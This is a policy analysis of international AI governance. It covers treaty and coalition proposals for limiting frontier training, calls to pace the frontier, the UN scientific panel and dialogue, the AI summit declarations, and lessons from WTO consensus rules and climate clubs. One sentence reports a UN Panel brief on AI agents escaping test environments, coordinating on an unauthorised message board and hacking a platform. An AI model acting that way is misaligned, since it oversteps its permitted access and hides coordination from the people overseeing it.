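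MIRI lists several ways the plan could go wrong. Monitoring non-members is most expensive at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the cost. This could deter small countries, though MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for much of the early monitoring. Companies may lobby against joining if competitors abroad face no such rules. The plan's main premise is that the coalition holds most of the chips and the developers able to use them, which would no longer be true if China stayed out.

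Algorithms are the harder problem. MIRI concedes that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little computing power many years. The sixfold estimate does not refute that, because it assumes that rich laboratories can experiment freely, which the treaty would prevent. But outsiders could still use methods that are already published. The treaty's technical body could immediately lower the legal limit on training for 30 days unless the governing council objected. With each reduction, inspectors would have to find more sites, including smaller ones.

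MIRI argues for starting with a small coalition, but would ideally like participation to be at least as wide as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined.

### A coalition of democracies

China would be a founder of MIRI's coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposed a coalition of democracies that would begin without China. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and withhold them from adversaries, coordinate their testing of models, and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. Countries less naturally aligned with the founders could join once they met the coalition's standards. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, but thought the coalition would be worth having even if some governments never did, because it could "contain and outcompete"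 those committed to repression.

This plan deliberately leaves China out. Anthropic had argued in May that tighter controls might secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It expected that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and it thought talks with China would be most productive when the United States was far ahead.

A lead of that kind would help members defend themselves, a benefit they could keep within the group. It would help less with limits on training, because the coalition would slow Chinese laboratories down but have no inspectors in them and no safety agreement with them.

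In the Toda Peace Institute commentary *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objected that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves out the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. Governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system for rivals as well as friends. Ryan argued that inspectors need to see where the risks are, not only where governments already trust one another. He added that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan as recipients of benefits, although weak cyber defences and overstretched hospitals leave many of them especially exposed.

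The point about inspection is strongest for frontier training, where it mainly supports including China. An agreement between the United States and China could address much of that concern without the other 190 or so governments. Ryan's argument for wide participation fits AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons better, since attackers can download a model and work from almost anywhere. He proposed a UN General Assembly process to design ways of verifying rules on frontier AI. He also proposed a body with authority beyond any single coalition to restrict the most dangerous systems.

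Ryan also acknowledged an example that counts against his own side. Negotiators worked for a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concluded that governments should start early on AI. But an early start may not be enough if talks take a decade and the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run can fall from 29,000 to 130 in three years.

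### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, or slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress, although it did not define how pacing would work.

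*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

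This changed his June position in one respect. He now treated China as a government to negotiate with over the speed of development, as well as a rival to contain, but he still left it out of the group that would share chips. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him as saying that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He moved closer to Ryan's position on including the main rival, but none of his three steps calls for an institution open to all states.

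The two halves of the plan fit together because the length of a lead limits how much the leader can delay. If Chinese companies keep up their pace, American companies with a six-month lead can delay their own progress by six months in total before China draws level, whether they stop outright or work at half speed for a year. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which is about the length of the lead that Anthropic thought tighter controls could secure.

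Short delays don't require a foreign partner. Abu Baker argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for a month without losing the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that American pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal. In November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026) called this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

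A longer pause depends on what China would accept. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress thought it was worth asking China whether it would. It reasoned that the Chinese Communist Party has its own interest in preventing a runaway American model from threatening its rule, and it proposed that the two governments begin by defining which AI dangers are genuine security threats. Another think tank, IFP, recommended that the two governments and other countries with national AI institutes prepare verification methods now, so that an agreement would be possible later.

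Chinese critics saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei wanted both China's help with pacing and a wider American lead over China. In a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. If he is right about China, a pacing agreement that left the chip controls in place indefinitely would have trouble getting China's signature, which it needs most.

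## What the UN process and the AI summits have produced

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from 33 countries, a year to recommend how the world should govern AI. For their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the experts checked which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, the most possible because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South and about 61 percent of the UN's membership, belonged to none. The count leaves out texts that all UN members had approved, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so it measures how many countries the smaller groups had left out.

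### Two new UN bodies

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan for digital cooperation in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. They settled the terms 11 months later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years, with no more than two from any country or employer. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe dangers but cannot tell governments how to respond. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Neither body's mandate covers military AI, and both depend on existing UN staff and voluntary donations.

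The United States let that resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on appointing the 40 experts and called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, two countries abstained and the other 72 did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. A consensus rule would have let the United States block the appointments, but a majority vote cannot make the American government, or the companies it regulates, cooperate with the Panel.

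### The Geneva session and its summary

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

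Governments did not agree on what the Dialogue was for. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Japan's statement did not mention them either, so the split was not simply between democracies and their rivals. The scholars found that governments said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. They thought access to the technology, along with the ability to govern it, was the theme that could lead to commitments.

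China also emphasized access. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted AI governance to run mainly through the UN and to focus on capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026). He added that countries had the right to choose their own AI products without being forced to pick a side.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

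- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are the co-chairs' own observations, and governments did not vote on them. UN members have formally created the two bodies, set their meeting schedules and chosen the Panel's members. They have not agreed on any rules for AI developers or for themselves.

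The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, will be harder. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The session will take place three and a half years after Guterres convened his advisory body.

The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly can extend or end both bodies. Oweke (2026) writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that governments could use the review to start work on a legal instrument or to shut down the UN's AI mandate. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, thinks such countries see the UN as protection against depending on technology and rules they had no part in making.

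### How the leading AI states behaved

American officials have opposed UN governance of AI all year. In February, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

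China has supported the UN process at every step. This has required little of China, since the process has produced no rule that a Chinese company must follow. China is also building its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The UN's work has not required either government to change what it does at home, so it does not yet have any measurable depth.

### Agreements outside the UN

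The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, are the oldest of the main agreements outside the UN. The OECD's members and six other countries adopted them in May 2019, and the G20, which includes China, based its own principles on them a month later. One of the five OECD principles covers safety, security and robustness.

The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that October. Under the code, companies should test advanced models for dangers such as help with making weapons, offensive hacking and the ability to copy themselves.

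The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. For private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures. This was a compromise with the United States, which took part in the drafting and wanted to leave companies out. The treaty does not require states to apply it to national security work and sets no limits on training frontier models.

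The summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the two leading AI states, the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They agreed to study these risks together, while each country would develop its own testing policies.

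In Seoul in May 2024, ministers went further and agreed to work on thresholds for "severe" risks, including models helping to build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). It is unclear whether the more specific wording kept China out. Sixteen AI companies, only one of them Chinese, made separate voluntary promises about when they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety, which led to a network of government institutes that test models.

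In Paris in February 2025, 57 countries signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain refused. Press reports said 58 countries had signed, probably because the statement's list names Estonia twice. A year later, the two leading AI states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Malay Mail (2026) initially reported 86 endorsing countries, but the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90, including Russia and Iran.

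The table lists these texts by size. For the texts from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the time shown starts at the previous summit.

| Text | Members | Time from launch to text | Legal force | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 and EU | 5 months | Voluntary | Testing for weapons, hacking and self-copying |
| Safety institute network (2024) | 10 countries and EU | 7 months | Voluntary | Joint work on testing |
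| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 countries and EU | 7 months | Voluntary | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and EU | 5 months | Voluntary | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control |
| OECD principles (2019) | 42 countries at launch | 8 months | Voluntary | Part of one principle in five |
| Paris statement (2025) | 57 countries and EU | 9 months | Voluntary | One short paragraph |
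| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 57 countries and EU took part in drafting | 25 months | Binding on states that ratify | Risks to rights and democracy |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries and EU | 12 months | Voluntary | Security, but no mention of "safety" |
| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue (2025) | 193 countries | 11 months | Creates UN bodies, with no duties for developers | Safe systems are one of seven topics |

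Small groups reached agreement faster, but whether a text was legally binding seems to have affected the speed more than the size of the group did. The Council of Europe's drafters, who were writing binding rules, took more than twice as long as the UN's 193 members took to agree on a non-binding text.

### Why the safety language faded

The summit texts covered safety less as more countries signed. The Bletchley text referred to catastrophic harms and the Seoul text to risk thresholds. In Paris, the signatories wrote three sentences under the heading of trust and safety, in which they praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". The New Delhi text recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" for security and mostly takes note of voluntary projects to spread AI skills and computing resources.

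But governments had changed too. Joe Biden was president during the first two summits, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before Paris. The two smaller summits therefore came before the change in American policy and the two larger ones after it, so we cannot tell from the four texts alone whether the size of the summit or American policy mattered more.

Other evidence suggests that policy mattered more than membership. In March 2024, when the United States still favoured international work on AI safety, it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. All 193 members accepted it without a vote, although it was much vaguer about the dangers than the Bletchley text. Safety also became less prominent where membership hardly changed. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards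 and Innovation, and the international network dropped "safety" from its name. The new names show what governments wanted to emphasise, though not that the testing changed.

The weakness of the Paris summit's statement is harder to blame on the United States. The United States did not sign, so the other countries could have written a stronger text without it, though they may have hoped until the end that it would sign. France had also chosen a broader agenda than Britain had for its summit, one that included jobs, investment and energy. Britain refused to sign partly because, it said, the statement did too little on national security, so the broader agenda lost the support of at least one government that wanted more on that subject.

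The United States endorsed a declaration in New Delhi the day after Kratsios rejected global governance there. It could do both because the declaration committed it to nothing. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program fits this well if the least enthusiastic party was the United States rather than one of the dozens of newcomers. An agreement between the United States and a single partner would have faced the same limit. Widening the summits probably explains why later texts had so much about access and skills, which many of the new participants cared about most. It explains the loss of the safety content less well, since governments can put both subjects in one declaration.

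Safety has since returned to the agenda at the UN, the widest forum. In September 2026 the UN Panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Panel could be this direct because its experts do not need 193 governments to approve each sentence. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and Oweke reports early signs that it will focus on safety and security again. If around 90 countries sign a text there as strong as Bletchley's, that will be good evidence that the size of the group was not the main obstacle.

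### One central body or many

By 2023 researchers had made 47 proposals for international AI institutions, according to a survey cited in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many copied an existing body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether the world needed one main organisation.

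They saw two main advantages in a central body. It would have more political weight than scattered forums, and it would be more efficient, since governments would have fewer meetings to pay for and attend. That matters most to small countries with few diplomats. But a central body could be slow to set up and adapt, and it would have trouble combining strict rules with wide participation. They were undecided about forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. A central body could prevent it, but forum shopping can also let states get around a body that has stopped working. They concluded that a central organisation could be better than fragmentation if it were well designed, but worse if it were badly designed, because it would be hard to replace.

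*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* more firmly favored using many bodies. It argued that scientific assessment, common standards, sharing AI's benefits and collective security call for institutions with different members, and that these institutions can work at the same time without waiting for a treaty. It acknowledged that overlapping bodies can duplicate work, leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments to account.

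Events since then have mostly followed the Carnegie model, with its benefits and drawbacks. The G7 produced a code in five months, and the Seoul ministers could discuss severe risks without China's consent. But there are now two international scientific reports on AI, one from the UN Panel and one that grew out of the Bletchley summit, and no forum is responsible for reconciling them with government policy. Oweke worries that without a credible centre, the states with the greatest reach will set rules that others have to adopt.

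The UN's Dialogue is a weak central body, because it can bring everyone together but has no authority over the other bodies. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard for governments to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The Dialogue's weakness makes it less dangerous by Cihon, Maas and Kemp's standard, since the Assembly can redesign or close it at the review, while a treaty organisation with fixed voting rules would be much harder to undo.

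## Consensus at the World Trade Organization and agreements among some members

The WTO's 166 members, which account for 98 percent of world trade, have found the organisation very hard to change. Its founding treaty allows votes on many questions, but members still follow the GATT's practice of deciding only by consensus, according to EPRS (2024), the European Parliament's research service. A decision passes unless a member openly objects, so a government can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent.

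The Doha Round of world trade talks began in 2001 and never produced a comprehensive agreement, as the British think tank Chatham House notes. Negotiators treated its many subjects as a single package, in which no part was final until every part was. A country could accept losses on one subject in return for gains on another, but a dispute over one subject could hold up the rest. If a package had 20 subjects and each had an independent 95 percent chance of agreement, the whole package would have about a 36 percent chance.

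Farming caused the worst disputes. Developing countries wanted the United States and the EU to cut their farm subsidies, while the United States wanted China, India and Brazil to open their markets further. In July 2008 the talks broke down over how easily developing countries could raise tariffs when food imports surged. Only seven members took part in that argument: the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil, China and India. Excluding the other members would not have settled it, so Doha is weaker evidence for small groups than Naím suggested. Members have since completed narrower agreements by consensus, including one on fisheries subsidies that took effect in 2025.

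### The empty Appellate Body

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel of experts decides the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body should have seven judges serving four-year terms, and it needs three to hear a case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked every appointment since 2017. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new appeals. Kanth reports that all seven seats are now vacant.

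On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacant seats on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body's judges created rights and obligations that governments had never accepted, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The proposal had 130 sponsors in January and has since gained two more, but the decision requires consensus, so a single member can still block it.

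The vacancies also let countries escape rulings. Under the GATT, a country that lost a case could block the decision against it. The WTO's founders ended this in 1995 by making a panel's ruling binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. But a ruling cannot become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can now appeal to a court with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. By vetoing appointments, the United States has given every losing country back much of its old power to block rulings. At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. Even if Brazil wins, the United States could appeal and avoid a binding ruling.

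Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It covers only disputes between participants, and the United States is not one, so it cannot help Brazil in this case.

### Three routes around a veto

Members that want new rules among themselves can try a closed agreement, whose benefits go only to participants. Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty contains two agreements among some members, on civil aircraft and government procurement. Under the procurement agreement, governments let one another's companies bid for public contracts. The Global Solutions Initiative notes that they do not have to offer the same access to other WTO members. This is an exception to the most-favoured-nation rule, which normally requires a member to treat all WTO trading partners equally. But adding an agreement to Annex 4 requires consensus,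 so members left out of a new closed agreement can block it.

Critical-mass agreements avoid this problem by giving the benefits to all WTO members. In the 1996 Information Technology Agreement, participants promised to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and other electronic goods from every member. The agreement would take effect only if countries with about 90 percent of world trade in those products had joined by April 1997. The first 29 signatories had about 83 percent, and enough others joined over the next few months to meet the threshold. Each participant then wrote the cuts into its schedule, the list of its commitments to all WTO members.

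The third route began in December 2017, when groups of members announced joint initiatives on services regulation, investment facilitation and e-commerce. Any member could join, and the talks did not need a mandate from all members. The services group finished first, and its participants put the new rules into their own schedules. Third World Network, a critic of these initiatives, argues that the Information Technology Agreement was no precedent for this, because it lowered tariffs on particular products and did not create new rules for regulators. The investment and e-commerce groups wanted their agreements added to Annex 4, which requires consensus.

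### Investment facilitation at Yaoundé

The investment agreement is modest. Governments that join must publish their rules for foreign investors, simplify their procedures for approving investments and cooperate with one another. Jose notes in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* that the agreement does not require them to open any industry to foreigners or let investors sue them before international tribunals. Developing countries can make some obligations conditional on receiving technical help. This probably made joining more attractive, as financial assistance seems to have done for the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied.

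| Date | Members backing the agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 70 | Talks began |
| February 2024 | 123 | Ministers published the finished text and asked to add it to Annex 4 |
| February 2026 | 128 | India and Türkiye still objected, but South Africa had said it would stop blocking |
| March 2026 | 129 | Bangladesh joined, Türkiye dropped its objection and India blocked the agreement alone |
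| September 2026 | 131 | India proposed principles for safeguards on such agreements |

The decisive meeting on adding the Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement to Annex 4 took place on 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Earlier that week, ministers had given Türkiye a standing ovation for withdrawing its objection. The WTO's *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement*, a press release from the agreement's coordinators, counted 165 of 166 members in favour. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, put the number at about 130, so the higher figure may include members that simply did not object. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, wrote that his country had shown "the courage to stand alone", according to Outlook India's *India Opposes China-Led IFD Pact’s Entry into WTO Framework*.

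Ministers made little more progress on the rest of the conference's agenda. They adopted three narrow decisions, on small economies, fisheries subsidies and help for developing countries with product standards, according to the chair's summary in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). They failed to agree on agriculture or a plan to reform the WTO, and they let a longstanding ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions expire.

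Sixty-six WTO members with around 70 percent of world trade nonetheless agreed to bring their e-commerce agreement into force among themselves while they kept seeking a place for it in Annex 4. By July there were 67. India and Pakistan then asked why the WTO's director-general had agreed to hold the ratification documents for a deal the membership had not approved. Pakistan did not object to the deal's content, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States argued that the director-general had no authority to hold the documents, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

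India's position may be softening. In September it circulated principles for "guardrails", conditions under which the WTO might accept agreements among some of its members. *Club-in-the-club* predicts this kind of movement, since the members that want to do more can threaten to act on their own. But India had hinted at a change in March, and its paper also followed a summit and talks with China, which supports such agreements. Experts disagree about whether India has changed its mind, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the October meeting ended without concrete decisions. The investment agreement remains outside Annex 4.

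### Why objectors defend the veto

India argues on legal grounds that nobody authorised the talks. WTO members had dropped investment from their negotiating agenda during the Doha Round, and India thinks a group of members had no right to bring it back. Supporters reply that members have made plurilateral agreements before without a mandate from the full membership.

Objectors also worry about who decides what the WTO works on. Members had long promised talks on cotton subsidies and on poor countries' public food stocks. The Yaoundé conference produced nothing on either, while the investment agreement got its own ministerial session. SEATINI Uganda's *African CSOs Reflections on MC14* (2026), a statement from African civil society groups, warned that accepting the agreement would "open the floodgate" to more like it. Parallel talks are also easier for governments with large delegations. In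 October several small delegations complained that they could not keep up even with the meetings on WTO reform.

Agreements among some members can reduce the leverage of those left out. Suppose that rich countries would gain 10 from digital trade rules covering every member and lose 6 from cutting their farm subsidies. If poorer members can block the digital rules, they can offer their consent in exchange for subsidy cuts, and the rich countries still gain 4 overall. But if rich countries can gain 7 from digital rules among themselves, they have no reason to cut their subsidies. The poorer members take on no new obligations, but they can no longer exchange their consent for farm reform. A small country may have little else to offer, whereas a country with a large market can put pressure on others by threatening to close it.

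Countries that stay out of an agreement may still end up following its rules. Third World Network quotes Australian officials telling a parliamentary committee that, if enough members joined, the joint initiatives could become "new de facto trade rules". An exporter in a country that never signed might have to follow digital standards used in 70 percent of world trade. Its government could join later, but only after the main terms were settled. Paraguay defends consensus, arguing that it gives the WTO's decisions legitimacy and authority, according to the South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026).

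### What outsiders keep and lose

Supporters reply that an open agreement takes no rights away from anyone. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, said the investment agreement places no obligations on members that stay out and that all of them will benefit. He is right about the legal obligations. An Indian company building a factory in South Korea would go through the same clearer procedures as a company from a participating country.

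But some benefits go only to countries that join. The European Investment Bank plans to offer up to €300 million for projects in selected countries that have joined. A country that stays out could miss that money, and could also lose investors who see joining as a sign of good administration. Jose cautions that such reforms rarely decide where companies invest, so the loss of investors is probably small.

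The claim about leverage is harder to test, because a veto can deter members from ever proposing bad agreements, and those successes are hard to observe. Vetoes have a poor record of winning concessions. Developing countries could block packages throughout the Doha Round and still did not get the farm reform they wanted. India's veto at Yaoundé won nothing on agriculture. Linking negotiations on different subjects can also hurt the poorest members, which had sought to keep special trade treatment for longer after leaving the official category of least developed countries. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, disagreements over digital trade blocked other major decisions at Yaoundé, and ministers left without agreeing to the extension.

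The strongest members can use the veto too. The United States has used it to keep the Appellate Body empty against the wishes of 132 members, many of them small countries with few other ways to make a large one obey the rules. A small country has the same formal right to object, but it has more to fear from retaliation and is less likely to hold out alone for years.

Many developing countries do not seem to share India's fears about the investment agreement. Its backers include 94 developing economies, 29 of them among the least developed. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group criticises plurilateral agreements, yet two thirds of its members have joined this one, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). A government may join without enthusiasm because it expects the rules to spread anyway. India probably objects more to the precedent than to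 the content. In St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal point out that India has already made similar reforms at home.

The reply therefore works well for the investment agreement, under which participants improve their own administration, but less well for e-commerce, where a group with most of the world's trade can set standards that outsiders have to meet. In both cases, members lose some bargaining power when others no longer need their consent, though the WTO's record suggests that this power has gained them little.

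### When free riders do little harm

Coverage thresholds ensure that most of the gains go to the countries that open their markets. Suppose that opening participants' markets for a product would bring exporters around the world 100 in extra profit and cost participants 85 in lost protection for their own industries. If participants' companies make 90 percent of the exports, the group gains 90 and comes out 5 ahead. If they make only 83 percent, the group loses 2.

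This also makes the threat to wait believable, because a group that would lose money at 83 percent coverage has good reason to wait. A country with 8 percent of the trade would then know that the deal depended on it, while a country with half a percent could stay out at little cost to the others. In the 100-state example, by contrast, the last state could safely refuse to join because the other 99 would still have gained by going ahead without it.

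Some reforms need no participation threshold, because each country gets most of the benefit from its own efforts. A government that speeds up its investment permits may attract more investors whatever other governments do. *Open Plurilateral Agreements* argues that cooperation among some members can be the best available response to certain regulatory problems, rather than a poor substitute for consensus. But if governments would have made these reforms anyway, the agreement is shallow, and its main contributions would be technical help and a commitment that might make the reforms harder for later governments to reverse.

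Sharing an agreement's benefits with countries outside it works badly when participants bear heavy costs and outsiders can take their business. If a few countries cut farm subsidies, farmers elsewhere gain customers without giving anything up. Such a group needs nearly every large producer to join, or a way to penalise those that stay out, such as carbon tariffs, whose legality WTO members dispute.

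Agreements on AI could use each of these designs. Governments could publish safety research and testing methods for everyone, since participants lose little when outsiders use them and may be safer as a result. Governments could also agree that limits on frontier training would take effect only once states with 90 percent of the world's advanced computing power had joined. That would reassure companies worried about losing customers to unrestricted competitors. It would give less protection against a catastrophe, because the remaining tenth might be enough to train a dangerous model.

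## Climate clubs and trade penalties on outsiders

A climate agreement that cannot attract every large polluter can still make staying out expensive. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club whose members would each keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, using a tax, a market in emission permits, or both. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus presented this as an idealised blueprint and warned that it could endanger the world trading system.

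Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon released in making them. Nordhaus thought this would put too little pressure on outsiders, because much of a country's pollution comes from things it does not export. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, for example, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. A uniform tariff is cruder, but it affects all of an outsider's exports to the club.

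### Who joins, and at what price

Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, each a country or group of countries acting in its own economic interest. Without outside pressure, a region sets its carbon price to reflect only the harm its emissions do within its own borders. Nordhaus estimated that the average carbon price would then be about 12 percent of what would be best for the world.

He then tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. He also ran the model without penalties, starting with a group of the countries that had Kyoto targets, and the group dissolved.

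| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all 15 regions join | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All, at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 at a 1% tariff, all at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at a 2% tariff, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at a 9% tariff, and not all even at 10% |

To see why the tariff matters so much, suppose the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it gains $7 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining, because it would pay for cuts that mostly benefit other countries. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

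The tariff works less well at high carbon prices because it stays the same while the cost of joining rises. If each tonne of carbon does $25 of harm worldwide, a country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a price of $2.50 by itself, and joining would raise that by $22.50. If each tonne does $100 of harm, joining would raise the country's price by $90, and the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price. At medium tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target because so few regions joined. Cheaper clean technology would narrow the gap between the tariff and the cost of joining, and Nordhaus found in a later, multi-period model that clubs interact strongly with rapid technological change.

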